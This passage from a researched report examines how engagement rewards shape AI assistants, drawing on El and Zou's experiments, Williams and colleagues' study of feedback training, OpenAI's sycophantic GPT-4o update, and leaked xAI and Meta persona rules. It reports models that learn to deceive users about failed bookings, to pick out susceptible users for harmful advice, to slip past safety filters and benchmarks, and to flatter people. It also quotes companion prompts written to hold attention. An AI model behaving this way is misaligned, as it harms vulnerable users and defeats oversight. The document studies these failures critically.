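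El and Zou trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. Their simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the post that most of the simulated users chose, discards the other, and trains the model to make the winner more likely. If a is the article, m* the winning post together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and π the probability the model assigns to a text, training minimizes

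L₁ = −E[log π(m* | a)]

where E is the average over all the articles.

Their other method, text feedback, also uses the reasons that the simulated users gave for their choices. The model learns to predict what each of the 20 users thought of the two posts, m₁ and m₂, as well as to imitate the winner. If tᵢ is what user i wrote, training minimizes

L₂ = L₁ − λE[Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

where λ sets how much the predictions count; El and Zou set it to 1. A bare choice shows the model which post won, whereas the reasons might show it that users liked the vivid opening but found the ending dull.

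El and Zou tested the result by having the trained and untrained versions each write a post about every one of 1,024 new articles. Simulated users chose between the two posts on each article, and GPT-4o then checked the posts for disinformation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area.

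| Audience | Model | Training method | Choices won against the untrained model | Posts flagged before training | Posts flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Biographies | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Biographies | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
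| Demographics | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 2.70% | 2.38% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Text feedback | 55.7% | 2.70% | 4.79% |
| Demographics | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.1% | 5.86% | 4.39% |
| Demographics | Llama | Text feedback | 55.8% | 5.86% | 5.66% |

The abstract reports the second row as a 7.5% boost in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. The boost means that the trained model won 57.5% of choices rather than the 50% expected between equal models, not that its posts got 7.5% more likes. The increase in disinformation means that flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024.

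That row is also the most extreme of the eight. Training made every version more popular, but flagged posts became more common in three rows and less common in the other five, including all four Llama rows. The average share of flagged posts across the eight rows rose slightly, from 4.50% to 4.77%.

Some of these differences may be chance. Before training on audience feedback, a model's rate of flagged posts should be the same for both audiences. Yet Qwen started at 1.66% in one experiment and 2.70% in the other, and Llama at 7.78% and 5.86%, presumably because the models wrote new posts each time. A change of one or two percentage points is therefore weak evidence. Qwen's increase of 3.1 points with text feedback is less likely to be chance, and its rate also rose with the second audience, though by less.

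"Disinformation" also has a narrower meaning here than usual. GPT-4o checked posts only for numbers and quantitative claims that did not appear in the article. This check would miss an invented quotation or a misleading summary, and it would flag a correct figure that the model added from its training data. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 posts, a small sample.

El and Zou's example suggests an innocent explanation for some of the increase. An article about a bombing in Quetta reported at least 78 deaths. The untrained model's post gave no figure, the post after rejection fine-tuning correctly gave 78, and the one after text feedback gave 80. A post reporting 80 deaths would probably not attract more likes than one reporting 78. The simulated users may have preferred posts with specific details, so the trained model included more numbers and got more of them wrong. Readers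 would still be misinformed, but a developer could fix numerical errors more easily than a learned tendency to make false claims that attract likes.

The election task gives stronger evidence about political language. The models wrote campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and GPT-4o checked the speeches for charged populist phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". These phrases became more common with both models, both training methods and both audiences. With the biographical audience, for example, Qwen's rate rose from 26.7% to about 30%. Invented numbers in the speeches also rose with the biographical audience, but on average did not change with the demographic one.

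The election task shows that rewarding a model for an audience's approval can make its political writing more combative. It doesn't show whether the same reward would make an assistant favor a party, because a model writing campaign speeches is supposed to take the candidate's side, while an assistant answering a political question is not.

### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

To test one of their results on people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which made them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's description 56.2% of the time, almost the same rate as simulated customers. This suggests that the trained model's appeal carried over to real people in sales, but El and Zou did not repeat the test for social media posts or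 examine whether people rewarded the false claims themselves.

Other research gives reason to doubt that language models are good stand-ins for readers. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used tests that the news site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015, which randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. When asked which of two headlines readers would click more, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 picked the winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 picked it 72.1% of the time. The Qwen model tended to pick headlines phrased as questions, which readers clicked less often.

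Giving the simulated readers personalities may not help. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) compared a panel of ten personas with a single generic reader on the same archive, and Jung and An report that the panel ranked headlines worse. El and Zou used a panel of film characters, so their models may have learned to score well with other language models as much as with people.

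But Jung and An also found that the same Qwen model reached 86.5% after they fine-tuned it on records of earlier clicks. A social network has far more such records than any academic group, so it could train an assistant using much more accurate predictions of what its users react to. The effect of an engagement reward on a real platform could therefore be either larger or smaller than in El and Zou's experiment. The advantage of having more records depends on the metric, however. Jung and An could also predict likes on short videos fairly well, but their predictions of watch time from the text alone were little better than chance.

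Real audiences can also punish falsehoods in a way that El and Zou's simulated users could not. The simulated users saw only the two posts, so they could not tell that a number was invented. On X, someone who knows better can post a correction. That might teach a model to be accurate if its developer rewards likes, but if the developer rewards replies, the correction itself adds to the false post's reward.

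### Models that learn which users to mislead

An assistant that talks to one person in private can adapt to that person instead of to an average audience. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when some users approve of bad advice. The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model to make approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and repeated the process several times.

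They compared the model before and after training in four settings. In a therapy-like chat, users wanted support for harmful behavior such as drug use or violence, and within a few rounds the model had learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users the booking had gone through, because they could not see the error. It learned to nudge hesitant users toward risky choices such as trying cigarettes. On political questions, it inferred each user's opinion from how the question was phrased and agreed with it, however extreme.

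All the users in these experiments rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment so that only a small share of users rewarded harmful answers. Even when that share was just 2%, the model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving nearly everyone else sensible advice. In the main version, the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model also targeted them when the descriptions omitted these hints, so it could learn from other cues.

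This result matters for platform assistants because they can draw on a lot of information about each user, as X's terms allow Grok to do. A standalone assistant that remembers earlier conversations has some of the same information, so the risk extends beyond social networks. To test whether a small minority is enough, Williams and colleagues assumed that 2% of users are susceptible. They did not estimate the real share.

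The targeting could be hard for outsiders to detect. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores were often no worse than before training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference in the scores. An assistant could therefore pass a public benchmark and still tell particular users what they want to hear, because the benchmark's questions lack the personal details that prompt it to do so.

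Harmful behavior also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. No real users took part, though, and the researchers acknowledge that the feedback in the risky-choices setting was unrealistic because users who followed the bad advice always had a good experience and rated the model more highly as a result.

### Whether penalties for bad answers remove the effect

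A developer who wants the benefits of user feedback would naturally also try to penalize falsehood and harm. Instructions alone seem too weak, because El and Zou told their models to stick to the facts and Qwen still invented more numbers after training.

Williams and colleagues tried two stronger measures. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy chats but improved the model's scores on the public tests. They also used GPT-4o-mini to review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model switched to another form of deception. Instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, it talked users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This was much harder for GPT-4o-mini to recognize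 as harmful.

Meta's heart experiment had a more encouraging result, because the middle version kept most of its helpfulness and did not repeat goodbyes. Han and colleagues achieved this mainly by keeping the weight on hearts low. They suggest that a future version could reward predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness.

El and Zou propose checking for misbehavior during training, but they did not try it. Penalizing the misbehavior these checks find would probably work quite well in their social media task, because a program can compare the numbers in a post with those in the article. It would be much less effective for political answers, whose fairness is hard to check. Williams's booking task suggests that a model trained to please users will shift toward whatever misbehavior the penalty does not cover.

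### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest real-world case of this problem involved a standalone assistant, ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including changes to memory handling, more recent training data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable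 answers.

Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behavior. In a small A/B test, which tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts who tried it by hand said that its behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy internally for some time, but its release checks did not include a test for it.

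The company therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's impressions, and it gave the metrics more weight. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday, April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

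*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality, reliability and honesty problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new versions early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

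As in Meta's heart trial, OpenAI added a reward for users' approval to its other rewards, and GPT-4o's persona became more effusive. OpenAI then released the new version because users liked it, as in the theoretical case of selection by A/B test. GPT-4o was one of the most capable models of its time, so the problem is not limited to the small models that academics can afford to train. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its account an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shift came from the ratings.

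ChatGPT did not depend on a social network for its users, so a company can make this mistake without one. To attribute a platform assistant's flattery to distribution, researchers would have to show that the assistant receives stronger rewards of this kind, or different ones, such as replies in public threads.

### Flattery that comes from earlier training

Sycophancy can also appear before a developer trains on anyone's preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. They tested whether each copy abandons a correct answer when the user objects, agrees with the user's stated opinions, and is too eager to protect the user's self-image when giving advice.

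The models were already sycophantic after learning to follow instructions from example answers. Their scores at that point were at least 92% of their scores after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and reduced it or left it unchanged in the others. On the advice test, most of the increase came from the example answers. SmolLM3's score, for instance, rose from 41.2% to 76.6% at that stage and then fell slightly.

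These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account and Meta's experiment. The three open models learned from published datasets, not from the live reactions of people using a product, and a reward for hearts or thumbs up could still add to existing sycophancy. But Yang and colleagues' findings weaken the common inference that an assistant flatters its users because it was trained for engagement. If Grok or Meta AI flatters its users, the flattery may come from example answers that its developer wrote or bought, before any engagement metric played a part. An increase in flattery after a known change to the rewards would be better evidence, but usually only the developer has the records to show that.

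## Internal documents and staff accounts of persona design at xAI and Meta

Reporters have obtained documents and source code from xAI, and New Mexico's attorney general obtained messages and emails from Meta through a lawsuit. These records, now public, give outsiders a view of decisions they normally have to infer from an assistant's answers. A copy of a form that employees received is better evidence than a former employee's memory of a meeting, but even authentic documents were selected by people who had their own purposes for leaking them or filing them in court.

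### A time-based metric at xAI

Musk measured use of X in seconds before he reportedly did the same for Grok. In January 2024 he posted a graph of the total time people spent on X, with a seven-day average of 360.7 billion seconds. *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter* (Robison, 2024) reports that he called this measure the "hardest to game". A source at X told Robison that it excludes bots, whereas counts of daily or monthly users include logged-in bots.

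In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin cite two unnamed people who said Musk promoted a new metric at xAI, "user active seconds", in meeting after meeting. It measured how long people spent talking to Grok. The investigation as a whole drew on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, along with people familiar with Musk's thinking. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment, and X did not respond to a separate one.

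If the two sources are right, the man who ran both X and Grok adapted a measure of the social network for the assistant. But the new metric counted time spent with Grok, not time spent on X or the number of ads people saw there. A company without a social network could choose the same metric, and Chai Research measured the length of conversations in its companion app.

Measuring use in seconds gives long conversations more weight than quick answers. Half an hour with a companion character adds as much to the count as 90 factual questions whose answers each take 20 seconds to read, and making an answer shorter and clearer lowers the count. The effect on Grok's behavioral target would also depend on whether xAI tracked total time or time per user. Total time rises when accurate answers bring in new users, so xAI would still have a reason to improve accuracy. Tracking time per user would mainly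 encourage longer conversations, though the figure can also rise because lighter users leave, as Robison noted of X.

### Changes to the raters' work

In spring 2025, weeks before Musk left his government post, xAI gave its human data team a waiver that warned of "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content" in the material they would handle. The team oversees hundreds of AI tutors, the raters whose labels help train Grok. The Post obtained a copy of the waiver, and two former employees confirmed receiving it.

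The waiver is therefore the best-documented change to the raters' work, but it shows only what they would see. A company would also need people to read sexual requests if it wanted its model to refuse them. Some employees concluded that xAI was now willing to produce whatever would attract and keep users, but nothing quoted from the form confirms their interpretation.

Unnamed staff made claims that bear more directly on Grok's target. Three people told the Post that xAI had originally advised several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. Two said this had changed by summer 2025. One person who worked on the image generator had heard that labeling AI-made nude images was now allowed. Another, who worked on audio recognition, said the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations, which sometimes included depictions of sexual violence.

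These changes could have affected Grok in different ways. If raters skip a type of answer, their scores neither encourage nor discourage it. Once they start labeling it, the effect depends on which answers their guidelines favor, and the Post's sources did not describe those guidelines in detail. Training on explicit audio might only have helped Grok understand what people were saying. A former manager gave the clearest account of the purpose, saying that the team heard users' sexual conversations with Grok, some recorded in Tesla cars, while training Grok to take part in such conversations.

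The Post also describes a note in which human resources told the human data team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material. The reporters do not say whether they saw the note. It dates from soon after Musk returned to xAI. They place his return in early spring in one passage and after he left government in May in another. The waiver may therefore have come before he began promoting user active seconds. If so, the metric could not have been the reason for it.

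### The companions' prompts

Weeks after Musk's return, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. According to source code from Grok.com that The Post obtained and verified, Ani's instructions were to be possessive and extremely jealous, to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" from the user, and to be sexually explicit. Prompts for other companions were also written to hold attention. One called for a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now", and another included the advice "if the convo stalls, toss in a fun question or a random story".

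The news site 404 Media separately found prompts for several unreleased characters in the website's code. The characters included a doctor, a therapist, a loyal friend, a homework helper and a "crazy conspiracist", according to MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More*. The conspiracist was meant to spend a lot of time on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and watch videos from Infowars, a conspiracy-theory outlet. Its prompt also included the instruction, "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate."

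That prompt combines an explicit aim of keeping users engaged with material that is often political. It would have offered conspiracy theories as entertainment to people who chose the character, rather than slanting the answers that everyone gets. MediaPost did not know whether xAI would release it.

The companions' prompts fit a metric based on time better than one based on approval. When Meta trained its assistant to earn heart reactions, the model asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, whereas these prompts instruct the companions to ask more. Still, no published document connects the prompts to user active seconds, and a writer asked only to create a lively companion might have written the same lines.

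The companions are also weak evidence of X's influence. Their prompts were on Grok's website, and xAI first offered the companions to subscribers to SuperGrok, Grok's paid plan. Companion apps without a social network have the same reason to keep conversations going. Grok's public replies on X use a separate prompt, so Ani's instructions do not show what xAI wanted from those replies.

Later reports suggest that xAI judged the companions partly by engagement. According to the Financial Times, as cited in Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026), the companions drew less engagement than expected, which frustrated Musk. If so, telling a character to hold people's attention was not enough to produce the engagement xAI expected.

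Herald Business cites a report by The Information in which two former xAI employees said that more than half of Grok's traffic involved pornographic images and videos, adult role-play, or similar content. Some people sent such requests to Grok's coding model, apparently because it was cheaper. The report also describes objections from staff. The traffic figure doesn't measure the share of users or revenue, because one person can generate hundreds of images.

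Other accounts point to Musk's preferences. A former employee told The Verge that Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, told the Post that he often showed her messages asking xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based", a slang term for being boldly unconcerned with what others think. St. Clair is in a custody dispute with him, and people have used Grok to make abusive images of her.

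xAI instructed a companion to bring up a fun question when a conversation stalls. The simplest explanation is that someone wanted people to keep talking. A dislike of censorship could explain why xAI allowed Grok to talk about sex, but it doesn't explain this instruction. It isn't clear from the prompts whether the wish to keep people talking came from the metric, from Musk, or from the ordinary practice of companion apps.

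### Meta's dispute over romantic chatbots

Internal messages from Meta show people arguing over a decision. Most date from early 2024, when the company released chatbots designed as companions, and they became public in late January 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a Reuters report republished by LexisNexis, describes them.

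In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults have romantic conversations with characters presented as under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this. In February another employee reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also opposed letting adults use underage characters for romance, and that he believed companions should not have sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers.

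According to a summary of a February 20 meeting, Zuckerberg thought Meta should present its approach in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship" and be "less restrictive than proposed". He also wanted adults to be able to have "racier" conversations about subjects such as sex. The reason in the quoted passages is a principle about speech, with no mention of time spent or return visits. Zuckerberg may have held that principle sincerely, but it also suited a company that wanted people to use its companions.

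In March, one employee wrote to another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. The two also mentioned work on romantic chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also thought the approach to sexualized companions was unwise. He feared that teenagers could end up using the companions mainly for sexual interactions, asked whether Meta wanted to be known for that, and predicted a public backlash. His email shows that at least one senior executive expected such conversations to be popular, though it doesn't establish that their supporters favored them for that reason.

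Meta spokesperson Andy Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even these documents clearly show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users, and that adults should not be able to create underage characters for romantic purposes. The February message supports both claims. But a chatbot can be romantic without being explicit, so Zuckerberg could have given those directions and still allowed romantic chatbots for teenagers, as the March exchange suggests.

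In Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, a Meta representative replied that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram. The representative added that Meta had announced further controls in October 2025 and was now pausing teenagers' access to AI characters until the new version was ready. The reply describes Meta's later actions but does not explain why the company had refused the controls in 2024.

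Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages or memos cited in the filing, so its account of his views is secondhand. The Wall Street Journal had also reported in April 2025 that he wanted looser limits on Meta's chatbots. A spokesperson denied that Meta had overlooked protections for children and teenagers.

### The standards Meta used in training

Reuters obtained a much more detailed document in 2025. As Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reports, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" ran to more than 200 pages and covered both Meta AI and the other chatbots on Meta's apps. It defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training these products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed its authenticity.

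The standards allowed chatbots to flirt and role-play romantically with minors, within certain limits. They also covered political and factual answers. They generally banned hate speech, but an exception allowed Meta AI to write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also invent stories about public figures if it labeled the stories as untrue. It could not give definitive legal, medical or financial advice, or encourage people to break the law.

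Stone said the examples and notes about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He said Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualized minors and sexual role-play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. It had not revised other passages that Reuters questioned, declined to share the updated document, and did not comment on the example about race. A Meta representative told Engadget that the offending passages were hypothetical examples, not policy.

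That distinction makes little difference to raters, who use a guideline's examples to see how to apply its general rules. A rater who followed these examples would have marked such answers as acceptable. The 2024 messages also make it harder to dismiss romantic chat with minors as a drafting error, since employees were already discussing products that would offer it.

The standards, however, set limits rather than goals. According to the document, an acceptable answer was not necessarily ideal or even preferable. The effect of a loose limit therefore depends on what else the assistant's training rewards.

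Permissive rules and an engagement reward can together produce a persona that neither would produce alone. The earlier formula R = aQ + bE, where Q is quality and E is engagement, shows how. Suppose a character chatting with an adult could give a friendly answer with Q = 0.9 and E = 0.4, or a flirtatious one with Q = 0.8 and E = 0.7. If a = 1 and b = 0, the friendly answer wins 0.9 to 0.8, even when the rules permit flirting. If b rises to 0.5, the flirtatious answer wins 1.15 to 1.10, unless the rules forbid it.

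Meta has used both written standards and annotators' judgments for its chatbots. Nie and colleagues at Meta described training the model behind the company's AI characters on annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging. It is unclear whether those annotators worked under the standards. In a September 2025 letter to Zuckerberg, Senator Edward Markey asked for a copy of the standards and an explanation of how Meta used them in developing its chatbots.

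Markey (2025) also quotes a 2023 letter in which a Meta vice president said it was imperative to "take feedback and build models on data from teens, as well as adults". Meta thus wanted to train partly on teenagers' conversations. "Feedback" might mean reports of bad answers, signs of what teenagers enjoyed, or both.

The form of Meta's standards suggests that a social network could influence its assistant without using any metric. Networks have long written rules about which posts users may publish, and Meta's standards sort chatbot answers into acceptable and unacceptable in the same way. Evelyn Douek, an assistant professor at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material is different from a company producing it itself. If Meta's staff carried over the habits of content moderation, they may have asked whether an answer was tolerable when they should have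 asked whether it was good. This is a guess, though, and a company without a social network could also write rules about what its model may not do.

### Meta's retreat and the New Mexico case

Meta tightened its rules after they became public. At the end of August 2025, it said it was training its chatbots to stop discussing romance, self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with teenagers, and to direct them to professional help on subjects such as self-harm. According to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025), Meta also limited teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity. Spokesperson Stephanie Otway acknowledged that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new measures "interim changes". Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters in January 2026, the week before the New Mexico documents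 became public.

Meta's own tests had found serious failures about two months before Reuters reported on the standards. At the trial, Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified about an internal report dated June 6, 2025. It described red teaming, in which testers try to make a system break its rules. *Meta shares truth about troubled AI chatbot* gives failure rates of 66.8% for scenarios involving child sexual exploitation, 63.6% for sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% for prompts about suicide and self-harm. Meta said it had halted the product's release after these tests.

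NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* treats the results as evidence of poor protection. If Meta's account is accurate, they can also be evidence that a release test worked. Red-team prompts are designed to cause failures, so the failure rates do not show how often the chatbot would have failed in ordinary conversations. They do show that Meta had at least one safety check that could stop a release, regardless of the product's engagement numbers.

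New Mexico's case covered much more than chatbots. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law by misrepresenting the safety of its platforms to young people. The jury counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, totaling $375 million, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). A Meta spokesperson disagreed with the verdict and said the company would appeal, according to The Journal's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety*. The spokesperson said Meta works hard to keep people safe, is clear about the difficulty of removing bad actors and harmful content, and remains confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

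After a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on August 6 that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the health or safety of the community. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health. He also ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using them to simulate or discuss such interactions with minors.

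Meta said it would appeal this ruling too. The company said it had been working to identify and remove harmful content and would keep defending itself against claims that "misrepresent the facts" (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). Attorney General Raúl Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW (2026). The restrictions last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta pays a bond. The measures protect only children in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for introducing them, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The $25 billion penalty in PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) comes from a separate case about Facebook users' privacy.

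The judgment is strong evidence that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram for engagement. Biedscheid found that features such as notifications and recommendations served this purpose even when they harmed teenagers. He cited internal research from June 2023 that described the ranking of posts for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms". His finding on chatbots rests instead on testimony about how adults and adolescents can misuse them for sexual interactions. In explaining the order, he criticized Meta for professing surprise that people did not use the chatbots as instructed, even though it had argued at length that teenagers routinely evade its safety tools. Neither the finding nor the criticism required him to decide whether engagement metrics had shaped the chatbots' training.

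Arvind Narayanan, an expert on recommendation algorithms, told the court that Meta commonly relied on very short-term experiments and could instead measure value over the long run. Nie and colleagues tested new versions of the character model on users for one week each. The character developers may therefore have adopted the same approach as those who ranked posts, with the same risk of missing harm that develops slowly.

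### The links from metric to training

For a network's metrics to change an assistant, several things have to happen in turn. The evidence for each differs between the two companies.

| Link | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Managers track engagement with the chatbot | Two unnamed people describe user active seconds | Meta's researchers published the metrics they used for AI characters |
| The metric affects the choice of persona | Verified prompts tell companions to hold attention, but no document connects them to the metric | Meta's researchers describe optimizing AI characters for engagement; the 2024 messages on romance give other reasons or none |
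| Rater guidelines reflect that choice | The waiver shows what raters would see; unnamed staff describe the new rules | The content standards are authentic, but they set limits and not preferences |
| Raters' work changes the model | Unnamed staff describe training on explicit audio | The standards applied to training, and Meta's researchers describe how raters' judgments guided it |

xAI's weakest link is between the metric and the persona. A message asking for a more possessive Ani because user active seconds had fallen would fill the gap, but no such message is public. The report of Musk's frustration with the companions' engagement comes closest, and it concerns his reaction after their release.

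For Meta's AI characters, published research supports the whole sequence better than any leak does. The leaked standards show that the rules allowed romantic personas, and the court documents show that senior staff knew this was controversial. Neither shows how much of the romance came from training for engagement, since many people ask companion characters for romance unprompted.

Even Meta's case does not show that distribution had an effect. Its researchers measured use of the characters themselves, which a standalone companion app could also measure. A decision to release a chatbot version because it increased time on Instagram would be evidence of the network's influence, as would a reward for Grok replies that started long threads on X. None of the leaked or filed documents that reporters have described contains either.

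### Who chose the documents

Leaks overrepresent people who objected. Employees who were comfortable with xAI's companions had little reason to call a reporter, and former employees may have left on bad terms. Anonymity also makes it hard to count witnesses. When the Post attributes two claims to "two of the people", readers can't tell whether it means the same two. The Verge and The Information may have interviewed some of the same people, so agreement among these outlets is weaker confirmation than it appears. This problem affects the waiver and the source code less because the Post had copies.

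New Mexico selected its documents to win a case. Messages that showed a cautious decision or a harmless motive would have been less useful to the state. An employee's remark about a "Mark decision" might also look different beside the full discussion. Meta had its own records and a strong reason to publish any that weakened the state's account, but its public reply mostly interpreted the same documents differently. The filing is therefore good evidence that the dispute took place, but it is hard to judge from it how typical the dispute was.

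News coverage and lawsuits also tend to focus on certain subjects. Sexual conversations with children can lead to a trial, whereas a slightly more flattering persona or a small shift in political answers probably won't. The lack of leaked messages about political tuning is therefore weak evidence that no such tuning took place. One political decision that did become public had little to do with engagement. Meta hired the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to advise on political bias after one of its chatbots falsely connected him to the January 6 Capitol riot, according to The Decoder's article on the leaked standards.

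There is also no comparable set of leaks from developers of standalone assistants, so the leaks from xAI and Meta cannot show that platform assistants face unusual pressure. OpenAI has acknowledged that it gave too much weight to users' approval before the GPT-4o update, and its internal discussions might look much like those at xAI or Meta.

More of Meta's records may follow. Biedscheid ordered the company to file a report on its compliance, including with the chatbot restrictions, by June 30 and December 31 of each year the order is in effect. Meta will write those reports itself, so they will have the opposite bias from the records the state selected.

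## The instructions for Grok's replies on X and the failure of July 2025

xAI publishes some of Grok's instructions itself, so outsiders can compare what it asks for on different surfaces without waiting for a leak. It began doing this in May 2025, after the "white genocide" episode. At the time, few other major AI companies made their system prompts public, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*.

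The prompts for both the chat assistant and the "@grok" bot are in a public folder on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In September 2026, the folder had last been updated on November 18, 2025, according to SpaceXAI's GitHub page. The company was still using the site, where it had updated its published code for X's feed that September. The published prompts may therefore be out of date.

### What the prompts asked for in May 2025

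Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site, reproduces Grok's prompts as they stood on May 16, 2025. The chat app's prompt is mostly a list of features and subscription plans. The reply bot's prompt is much shorter and almost entirely about how to answer. An earlier step analyzes the post under discussion, and the bot turns that analysis into a reply. A third prompt is for the button on X that explains a post.

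| | Chat app | Reply bot on X | Explain button on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The shortest answer it can give, unless the user wants more | Up to 750 characters of plain text | A set number of short bullet points |
| Tone | The user's chosen style, if there is one | "Balanced and neutral", but also "extremely skeptical" | Objective, but willing to challenge "mainstream narratives" |
| Sources | May search the web and X | Treat search results as a first pass, not as Grok's beliefs | Prefer peer-reviewed research and be critical of sources |
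| X posts | May analyze posts and profiles | Answer from the analysis, without mentioning that it is replying to the post | Add background that is surprising, informative, educational or entertaining |

Some of these differences come from the format. A 750-character limit allows about 120 words, which leaves little room for qualifications, and a reply bot on any social network would need a similar limit.

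The political differences are harder to explain this way. xAI told the reply bot not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", while the app's main prompt contained nothing about politics or the media. Perhaps xAI thought skepticism mattered more on X because people often ask the bot to check facts. But xAI gave much gentler instructions to DeepSearch, Grok's research mode, telling it to be "diplomatic and empathetic to all sides". In none of these prompts did xAI tell Grok to match the mood of a post, and it came close to asking for engagement only when it requested "entertaining" background for the explain button.

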